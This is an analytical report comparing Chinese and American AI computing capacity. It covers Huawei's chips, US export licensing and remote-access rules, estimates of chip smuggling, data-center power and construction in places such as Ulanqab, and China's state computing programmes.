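Huawei may be stronger in practice than its rated speed per chip suggests, because its engineers concentrate on linking many chips together. The CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack. At 0.8 H100e per chip, a CloudMatrix comes to about 300 H100e. An NVL72 with B200 chips comes to about 164 H100e, based on the ratings for Nvidia's hardware in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

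By its specifications, a CloudMatrix is nearly twice as fast as the American system, but it needs five times as many chips. The links between its chips are slower, at 0.4 terabytes a second compared with 0.9 in the American system, but all of them can run at full speed at once.

Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, will connect 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can't give every pair a fast connection, so data crossing the system will pass through shared links that may be congested. This matters less for models that consist of many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each word. Operators can spread the parts across a large system, so each chip has less to store. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

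But larger systems can't make up for a shortage of chips. Even if Nvidia's customers got only a third of the rated speed out of their machines and Huawei's customers got all of it, Nvidia's 2026 chips would still do almost nine times as much work as Huawei's.

Huawei compares better on price. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. The 950DT's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second and the B300's delivers 8, so at those prices the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more than computing speed when a model is generating answers for users. The B300 provides about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar.

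Even if Huawei's chips are fairly priced, their supply is limited. The combined memory bandwidth of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026, including the 950PRs and those with foreign HBM, is about 6% of Nvidia's total, slightly above the 4% for computing power.

Chinese developers have also adapted leading models to Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek runs inference on them, but it failed to train its R2 model on them even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. CANN, Huawei's software, could improve quickly now that more Chinese developers depend on it. Better software can make a large difference. When the research firm SemiAnalysis ran two inference programs on the same Nvidia rack, one produced almost five times as much text as the other. If software raised only Huawei's output fivefold, Nvidia's lead would shrink to about five times, but Nvidia's customers can improve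 their software as well.

Adapting a model to Ascend also doesn't guarantee that a developer can buy enough chips. In the leaked transcript, Liang said DeepSeek wanted 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model and got 16,000. Those 16,000 would be equivalent to between 8,000 and 13,000 H100e, depending on the type. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025.

Reports of a gigawatt site with Chinese chips for Z.AI, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, suggest a much larger supply. The site would hold 480,000 H100e if the gigawatt is all IT power and the site matches the 480 H100e per megawatt of Huawei's site in Horinger. That would take over half of Huawei's 2026 output. If the gigawatt includes cooling and other losses, the site would hold 320,000 to 400,000 H100e, still more than a third of that output. The site is plausible if Z.AI fills it over several years,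 but a fast build would leave much less for everyone else. Even 480,000 H100e would be less than a third of what OpenAI already had.

### Licensed imports

Until 2025, American companies could sell chips to China if they slowed them down to meet the export rules. The main one was Nvidia's H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the halt in sales in April 2025, which Epoch AI counts as about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

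The H200 is much better for training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to refuse licences to sell such chips to China by default. In January 2026 it began judging applications case by case, under a rule called *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

The rule's easier review applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. TPP measures speed, adjusted for number format. BIS calculates it by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number. An H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the same as an H100, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at 20,919, and Nvidia's B200 is well over it at 36,000.

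Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists other conditions. Nvidia's sales to China can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States, and they can't take factory capacity away from those customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip travels to the United States for testing before it goes to China. A separate presidential order puts a 25% duty on each chip when it enters the United States, which gives the US government a share of each sale.

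By May the US government had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Later reports put the limit at 100,000 each. By then the obstacle was China's National Development and Reform Commission, which decides on every purchase and has let very few through because the Chinese government wants companies to rely on domestic chips.

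The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s. By early November, several large internet companies had each received about that many, Reuters' sources said in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Smaller numbers had arrived through intermediaries. If "several" means three to six companies, the mainland has 30,000 to 60,000 H200s from the larger deliveries.

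Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a small number of chips. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, out of total data center revenue of $107.6 billion. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 80,000 H200s, some of which may not have reached the mainland. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had none in its sales forecast, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

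About 600,000 more H200s are in storage in Hong Kong. American export rules treat the city as part of China, so Beijing is keeping the chips off the mainland. They equal about 600,000 H100e, or two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year, and include the fast memory that Huawei lacks.

Companies can't easily use H200s in Hong Kong either. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* puts the city's 47 data centers at about 581 MW in total. A server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 of the chips would need about 750 MW.

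Chinese companies are ordering weaker chips that don't need the same approval from Washington. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a professional workstation graphics card, at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference. According to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, Nvidia told partners they might get only 5 to 10% of what they asked for. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies, with deliveries starting in early 2027.

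### Smuggling

Smugglers have probably brought far more computing power into China than the H200 licences have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the upper figure would mean that most of China's AI compute at that time was smuggled.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on chips diverted from the legal supply chain and the other on sales to buyers in China. For the first, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through another company. In the other,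 Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

The researchers then adjusted for undiscovered cases. They assumed investigators find about a quarter of all diverted chips, a rate they based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. That alone would raise 282,000 to about 1.1 million. But some allegations may be false and some chips may have ended up elsewhere, so they lowered the estimate to 530,000.

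The second estimate starts with the sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's yearly sales, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and allowed for larger sales during the H20 ban. It then added a share for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result is about 700,000 H100e (range 230,000 to 2.3 million).

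The two estimates overlap, which is some reason to trust them, but they aren't fully independent because they share a few cases and both depend on what reporters happened to find. The first estimate is most sensitive to the detection rate. If investigators find 10% of diverted chips rather than 25%, the estimated total is two and a half times as large.

Other researchers got somewhat lower figures. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and reached 452,000 H100e in total. Epoch AI's estimate of sales in China also builds on Grunewald and Fist's method, so the agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

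Epoch AI estimates that 159,000 H100e were smuggled into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, when smugglers moved on to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. The trend since then is less clear. The Supermicro case probably closed one large route, and prices suggest that supply is short. By the end of October 2026, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times as much as a year earlier. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan.

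### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can rent machines in Malaysia, send its data to them over the internet, train a model there, and download the finished model. The data center's owner buys the chips, which stay in Malaysia.

From October 2023, American exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. But BIS had earlier advised that computing services fell outside its rules because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. Most companies concluded that Chinese firms could rent access to chips they couldn't buy. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

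Some Chinese companies may have bought chips through their subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether firms with operations in places like Malaysia obtained Blackwell chips this way without licences. BIS issued guidance in response on 31 May 2026.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling figures because it was generally legal. One rough clue is a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new US rule on rentals could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data center revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10 to 14% of Nvidia's data center revenue at its October pace. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.3 million H100e, more than twice what Huawei makes. The forecast is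 a weak guide, because it may include lost sales to customers who aren't Chinese. Nvidia expects no loss, because other buyers are waiting for the chips.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It takes 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, to reach that limit, or 223 of the newer B300s, which would fit in four of Nvidia's latest racks. Leading American developers train models on more than 100,000 chips, so no Chinese company could do comparable work below the threshold.

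Splitting the work between sites won't help much, because BIS counts data centers together if they share work over a network. The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them.

Suppliers must also ask each foreign data center operator which companies rent its machines and who owns those companies. If the operator won't answer, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a violation.

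Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. Until it has decided several, it is hard to tell whether the rule will end most large rentals or only bring them under American supervision.

BIS also argues that some of the old rentals were illegal because the 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data center's computing power. Nvidia had told operators earlier in November that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

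A separate part of the rule deals with smuggling. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. That exemption doesn't cover rentals, so an American cloud company in Singapore still needs a licence to rent a large cluster to ByteDance. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made at foreign factories, as Huawei did at TSMC.

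The rule still lets a Chinese company rent chips inside the United States, because those chips have never been exported. If the supplier reports the arrangement, the rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as the one that chooses videos for TikTok's users. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

The rule may not survive a court challenge in its present form, because a court could decide that BIS has the power to control where chips go but not who uses them over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

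## Electricity, land and construction speed

China is short of advanced chips but has plenty of the electricity, land and construction labour that data centers also need. American technology companies have the opposite problem. OpenAI calls the difference in power supply an "electron gap", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company may not have enough power for all the chips it is buying, according to Mint's *China's AI power play*.

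### Generating capacity and prices

China had 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, 16.1% more than a year earlier, according to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：去年末全國累計發電裝機容量同比增16%* (2026). That is an increase of about 540 GW. American companies added 53 GW in 2025, about a tenth as much, though this was the most they had added in a year since 2002, according to WAM's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach record high in 2026* (2026).

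The gap in usable electricity is smaller than the gap in capacity. In 2025, Chinese power plants produced the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full output, or 36% of the year, down 312 hours from 2024. Much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which depend on the weather, and the grid can't always take what they produce. China's capacity growth has also slowed. Capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, according to ITHome's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*, up 270 GW in ten months. American developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, but 24 GW of that was batteries, which only store electricity, and 6.3 GW was gas.

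Data centers are still a small part of China's electricity demand. Internet data services used 89 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in the first ten months of 2026, about 1% of the national total, although their use rose by 40.8%, according to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026). BloombergNEF expects all Chinese data centers to use 329 billion kWh in 2030, as The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* reports, while the head of China's energy regulator expects 800 billion. Chinese officials expect total demand to grow by about 600 billion kWh every year until 2030, so data centers would account for about a fifth of the growth even under the higher forecast.

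ChinaTalk puts the average industrial price of electricity at about 9 US cents per kWh in the United States and 6 in China, but Chinese prices vary a lot by place. Data centers in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, pay about 0.358 yuan (5.3 cents), according to *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben*, the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság's account of Financial Times reporting. The price is over 0.60 yuan (8.9 cents) in many large Chinese cities and about 0.80 (12 cents) in Beijing. Data centers in these cities therefore pay at least about as much as the average American factory.

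### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people, is about 350 km from Beijing, and a signal between the two cities takes about 4 milliseconds. Ulanqab's average temperature is 4.3°C, so outside air can cool servers for around ten months a year.

The city had more than 20.3 GW of renewable power at the end of 2025, two-thirds of its generating capacity, according to Yicai Global's *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China*. Inner Mongolia as a whole had 117 GW of wind power by June 2026 and about 130 GW of fossil-fuel plants, mostly coal-fired.

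Power is cheap there partly because the region produces more than it can use or send elsewhere. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, explains that China's 2026–2030 energy plan treats computing as a new source of demand for this surplus. The plan promotes direct power lines from wind and solar farms to data centers. Envision, a wind turbine maker with a large campus in Ulanqab, plans to power the campus this way, with batteries to smooth the output.

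Some claims overstate the savings. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Yicai that a data center in Ulanqab saves 5 billion yuan ($741.5 million) a year compared with other cities, according to Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. Caixin Global puts the data center's size at 1 GW, or about 8.8 billion kWh a year at full load. That much electricity would cost 3.9 billion yuan less in Ulanqab than in Beijing, and 2.1 billion less than in a city that charges 0.60 yuan per kWh.

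Reports about Ulanqab often don't separate signed projects from those already operating. The city had signed 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, according to Toyo Keizai's *｢AIデータセンター｣が中国･内モンゴルの草原地帯に集積する背景*, and 109 by November 2026, according to Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc biến thủ phủ khoai tây thành trung tâm AI*. Companies have committed to about 15 GW in the area.

Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much capacity is running. Caixin Global reports that Ulanqab's data services used 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, an average of about 0.9 GW and 85.2% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI finds that data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity, so the city perhaps had 1.2 to 1.5 GW of capacity in operation, about a tenth of what companies had committed to. The largest American campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1 GW of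 IT power.

| Stage | Project | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Signed or committed | All projects in the Ulanqab area | about 15 GW |
| Planned | DeepSeek's campus | 1 GW, partly running by early 2028 |
| Partly open | Envision's Galaxy Campus, since August 2026 | 2 GW planned |
| Under construction | Rest of VNET's first nine buildings | about 480 MW of IT power |
| Running | VNET's first four finished buildings | 221 MW of IT power |
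| Running | All data centers in the city, first half of 2026 | about 1.2 to 1.5 GW |

VNET, a Chinese data center operator, runs the Bayin campus in Ulanqab, and ByteDance may be the user. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the campus has computing power equivalent to 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips, all of it from Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Alibaba Cloud opened its first site in the city in 2020 and now operates nearly half of the city's data centers. Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布* also lists Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Apple among the companies with projects there. President Xi Jinping visited the city in October 2026 and asked officials to run the finished projects efficiently and complete the others on schedule.

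### Construction times

According to Financial Times figures, a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build in China and 18 to 24 months in the United States. Alibaba Cloud gives 6 to 12 months for China and says it can deliver a prefabricated data center in 100 days. Such figures are hard to compare because some are measured from approval, some from the first land clearing and some from when the site is ready.

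Epoch AI's satellite images allow a fairer comparison for three of the sites below. The figures for OpenAI's site in Abilene come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment.

| Site | Time until first operation | Power at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | under 8 months | 239 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 13 months | 147 MW |
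| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 15 months | 38 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 20 months | 42 MW |

The two American sites were faster and started with more power. Colossus 2 had an advantage because xAI moved into an existing building, but it kept growing quickly and reached 946 MW less than 16 months after land clearing began. VNET took 20 months to reach 221 MW.

These American sites are unusually fast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 24 months from approval to running chips for a typical large American project, an average that mostly reflects places like Texas rather than California. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The best American builders are at least as quick as China's, so China's advantage is probably that its ordinary projects run into fewer delays.

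Building quickly also has drawbacks. During its first winter, Stargate Abilene went offline for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

### What delays American projects

An American developer who wants grid power applies to a utility or grid operator, which studies whether its lines and substations can supply the site. If they can't, the developer has to wait for upgrades. Other large projects are waiting for the same engineers and equipment, including transformers, which change voltage. Manufacturers have struggled to make enough transformers.

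Capacity under construction in the main American data center markets fell to about 6 GW at the end of 2025, the first fall since 2020, according to figures from the property firm CBRE cited in Archdesk's *Global AI Data Center Construction 2026*. CBRE linked the fall to permits, zoning and trouble getting power. The figures leave out smaller markets, where companies have built some of the largest AI sites.

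Gas turbines for on-site power are scarce too. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, Taylor and Reolfi (2026) name turbine supply as one of the main obstacles to new gas plants. Developers cancelled only 1.5 GW of the 51.6 GW of fossil-fuel capacity they had planned at the start of 2025, so cancelled orders will probably do little to ease the shortage.

On-site gas can also lead to lawsuits. xAI put turbines for its Colossus data centers in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state border. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits. They believed there were 33, but state regulators later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from May. When the NAACP asked a court to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centers could not currently function without them.

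Residents outside China object to data centers' noise, water use and strain on the grid, and county officials can respond by temporarily halting new projects. China has little public opposition of this kind, according to CNN reporting in Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. Chinese residents still bear some of the burden. A 64-year-old potato farmer in Ulanqab gave up 0.7 hectares for data center construction and received a little over 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

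### Why delay costs more than expensive power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that time to power, the wait until a data center is running, affects its value more than the price of electricity does. They modeled a hypothetical 100 MW site with Nvidia's GB200 racks in each of ten countries, including the United States but not China. They projected revenue over twelve years, subtracted the cost of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, and gave later income less weight. They then changed one assumption at a time to see how much of its roughly $10 billion value the American site would lose.

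| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Price of on-site turbines doubles | $168 million |
| Price of natural gas doubles | $20 million |

The site would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity, and electricity would cost less than 5% of its revenue. A one-year delay would cost the owner much less than a year's revenue, because the owner still gets most of the income later and usually buys the chips later too.

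The result depends on strong demand, because a delay would cost less if rental prices fell or many chips were idle. Electricity probably matters more at a Chinese site with Huawei chips, because each megawatt costs the same to run but provides less computing to sell. Even so, a six-month delay, the typical gap between the reported American and Chinese construction times, costs only about 3.5% of the American site's value.

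### Cheap power and weaker chips

Huawei connects many slower chips, which uses more electricity, but Ulanqab's low prices should make this affordable. The calculation below compares Ascend chips at Ulanqab's electricity price with Nvidia chips at the average American industrial price. It uses the satellite-based estimates of 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power at Horinger and 1,200 at Colossus 2. A one-megawatt load running all year uses 8.76 million kWh.

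| Per H100e | Ascend in Ulanqab | Nvidia in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use per year | 18,250 kWh | 7,300 kWh |
| Price per kWh | 0.36 yuan (5.3 cents) | 9 cents |
| Electricity cost per year | about $970 | about $660 |
| Hardware cost | about $27,000 | about $16,000 |

The hardware costs are based on ChinaTalk's prices of $8 million for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and $2.6 million for Nvidia's NVL72. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead assumes $26 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt for every type of chip, which gives about $54,000 for Huawei and $22,000 for Nvidia. The Huawei figure is probably too high.

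Ulanqab's cheap power doesn't fully offset the extra electricity the Ascend chips use. The price would have to fall by another third, to about 0.24 yuan per kilowatt-hour, to match the American cost per H100e. But the result depends on which sites are compared. Epoch AI estimates 557 H100e per megawatt for VNET's campus and 920 for OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025. With those figures, the yearly electricity costs per H100e are almost equal, at about $840 for VNET and $860 for OpenAI.

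These figures leave out cooling and assume that the computers run at full power all year. A more realistic load of 60 to 80% would lower both costs by the same proportion. Cooling and other losses add less than 15% in Ulanqab, according to Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos*. That is less than at most sites, which narrows the gap a little.

Hardware costs matter far more than electricity prices. If electricity in Ulanqab were free, a company there would save $660 a year per H100e compared with an American one, or about $2,000 over three years, but it would still have paid $11,000 more for the hardware. Cheaper construction doesn't make up the difference either. ChinaTalk assumes that construction costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States, but each megawatt supports fewer H100e in China, so the building costs $12,500 per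 H100e there and $8,300 in the United States.

China Mobile's AI data center in Hohhot spent about 290 million yuan on electricity in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. That share may overstate electricity's importance, because these operating expenses probably leave out the cost of the chips.

Cheap power helps a Chinese company more when it has Nvidia chips. At 1,200 H100-equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, electricity for each H100e would cost about $390 a year in Ulanqab, $270 less than in the United States.

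### When power would become the limit

China would need far more chips before electricity limited its AI computing nationally. Chinese designers will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, which would need 2.3 GW of IT power at Horinger's efficiency. Filling 15 GW in Ulanqab with similar chips would take up to 7.2 million H100e, more than six years of production at the 2026 rate.

The government's 2030 target of 9.9 million H100e would need about 25 GW, including an extra fifth for cooling. Running at full power all year would use about 217 billion kWh, little more than a third of the demand growth officials expect in a single year. Goldman Sachs forecasts that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity in 2030, enough for roughly 160 million H100e.

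Local shortages could come much sooner. In parts of China, building the grid connection takes longer than building the data center, and BloombergNEF expects high prices and energy quotas to limit growth around Shanghai. Companies that can't move their work west may therefore run short of power while Inner Mongolia has too much.

The United States is much closer to its limit. If 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to American sites, in line with the country's current share of AI chips, those chips will need about 17 GW, including cooling, and draw 10 to 13 GW on average. The solar and wind farms planned for 2026 would supply about 15 GW on average if they produce a typical share of their rated output, 25% for solar and 35% for wind. The new gas plants could add up to 6 GW. Nvidia's chips could therefore use half or more of the new supply, before counting Google's and Amazon's chips or any other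 growth in demand.

In December 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers would be short 44 GW of power over the next three years. More efficient chips could help, although companies may respond by buying more of them. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. A power shortage would have to be severe to erase the American lead in new capacity. If American companies could power only a quarter of their share of Nvidia's 2026 chips, they would still add about 4 million H100 equivalents, almost four times as much as all Chinese designers will make that year.

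## China's state programmes for computing capacity

China's spare electricity and cheap land come partly from government planning, and since 2022 ministries have also issued plans for the data centers themselves. Companies pay for much of the construction, although news reports often describe it as one vast state-funded build-out. Several of the largest sums reported come from forecasts or drafts.

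### Directed, funded and owned

In state industrial mobilisation, a government directs industrial capacity to a national goal by changing what companies do, for example by getting them to build data centers in a different place, at a different speed or with different chips. Announcing a target that companies were going to reach anyway does not count as mobilisation.

A data center is state-directed if officials influence its location, size or equipment. It is state-funded if public money, such as the proceeds of government bonds, pays for at least some of it. It is state-owned if it belongs to a government-owned company.

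A data center can be in a region chosen by state planners, owned by the state, or funded by the state without meeting the other two conditions. Alibaba is a private company, but its data centers in Ulanqab are in a region that planners chose for data centers. China Mobile is state-owned, but it can pay for a data center with revenue from its customers. A private developer can also take money from a state fund and remain privately owned.

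The government's control over the builder also depends on its role. As an owner, it can appoint managers and give orders, and as a funder, it can attach conditions to the money. As a planner, it can refuse a permit or offer cheap electricity, but it will find it harder to make a private company build something unprofitable.

### The programmes from 2022 to 2026

East Data, West Computing began in 2022 with eight hubs and ten data center clusters, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*習近平考察內蒙 拓展算力優勢*, 2026). Four hubs are in high-demand regions: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The programme therefore concentrates data centers in parts of the east as well as moving work west.

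MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by six government bodies in October 2023, set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing capacity by 2025, with 35%, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. China had nearly reached both figures by the end of 2024. Li (2024) reports in *Plan to Accelerate National Computing Power Network Development* that a further plan from five authorities called for a basic national computing system by the end of 2025.

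The next programmes focused more on connecting data centers. In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology planned to set common technical standards by 2026 and link most public computing facilities by 2028. It described the approach as led by the market and promoted by the government.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. The government promised to coordinate where data centers are built, buy computing services itself and explore building very large AI clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads the provisions on location as an attempt to restrain local officials, who had rushed to build data centers without enough attention to demand or power supply.

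In April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, made computing one of "Six Networks" for national investment, according to Xinhua's *"十五五"开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026). The programme, which also covers water, power grids, communications, underground pipelines and logistics, is meant to support economic growth as well as technology.

In its September plan for communications, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, or about 9.9 million H100e. The ministry also planned clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 AI chips. China already had a 100,000-chip cluster using only domestic chips, which started operating in Zhengzhou in August, according to state television, as cited by Lianhe Zaobao.

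On 9 October 2026, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见*, a set of guidelines on developing "new quality productive forces". The guidelines cover far more than data centers, although some reports make them sound like a data center programme. Xi Jinping introduced the slogan "new quality productive forces" in 2023. Deutschlandfunk's *Zentralkomitee der Kommunistischen Partei und Staatsrat veröffentlichen Leitlinien zur Entwicklung von Spitzentechnologie* (2026) explains it as a shift from growth in quantity to growth through technology.

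According to etnet, the guidelines contain 19 measures in five areas, including basic research, robots, new medicines, nuclear fusion and the management of skilled workers. They include computing supply in the "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) lists the national computing network alongside a national blockchain network. Neither summary gives a capacity target or a budget for computing.

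A week later in Ulanqab, Xi praised the region's computing industry but warned against disorderly expansion and ruinous competition, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. A roadmap issued by three government bodies on 26 November is similarly cautious. They will support clusters of more than 10,000 chips "in an orderly manner" and set up a single national platform to monitor and schedule computing, Global Times reported.

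In October the central government opened China National Data Group, its 100th directly administered company, as Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* reports. The company's main job is to develop and share data, including data for training AI models, rather than to supply computing capacity.

### How each instrument affects a builder

The target of 9,800 EFLOPS mainly guides officials and banks, and doesn't oblige any company to build a particular share of the capacity. In its plan, the ministry tells departments to secure land and electricity for projects and encourages financial institutions to support them.

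Siting rules affect builders more directly. The 2023 action plan called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where data centers had filled less than half of their rack space. Under a 2024 plan on energy use, for which the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other agencies share responsibility, cities below that threshold should in principle approve no new large data centers. Other large projects should go first to the hub clusters, which were to get at least 60% of the country's new capacity by the end of 2025.

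Efficiency standards also push builders toward cool places. By 2030, new large sites must use less than 1.2 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, down from a limit of 1.25 in 2025. Cooler outside air makes this easier to achieve in Inner Mongolia than in Shanghai.

The government can build computing capacity itself through the state-owned telecom carriers. The commission that acts as their owner was one of the six bodies behind the 2023 plan. China Mobile plans to triple its AI computing capacity by 2028 using Chinese chips, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*. It is also developing gigawatt-scale sites, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The carriers' fibre networks also make private companies' remote sites usable.

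Long-dated government bonds could pay for some of the carriers' work. They usually run for more than ten years, which gives projects a long time to earn back their cost. The bonds suit buildings, fibre and power lines better than chips. The Nvidia H100 went from the best chip available to the middle of the range in about four years, so the government could still be repaying the debt long after operators had replaced the chips.

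State investment funds mostly buy shares in technology companies, and any effect on data centers is indirect. Nover's *China announces a state backed AI fund* describes a venture fund, announced in March 2025, that should raise $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms. That is about $7 billion a year for AI and other technologies. Some large Chinese banks were also aiming for around 30% growth in loans to innovative companies, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in the DigiChina forum.

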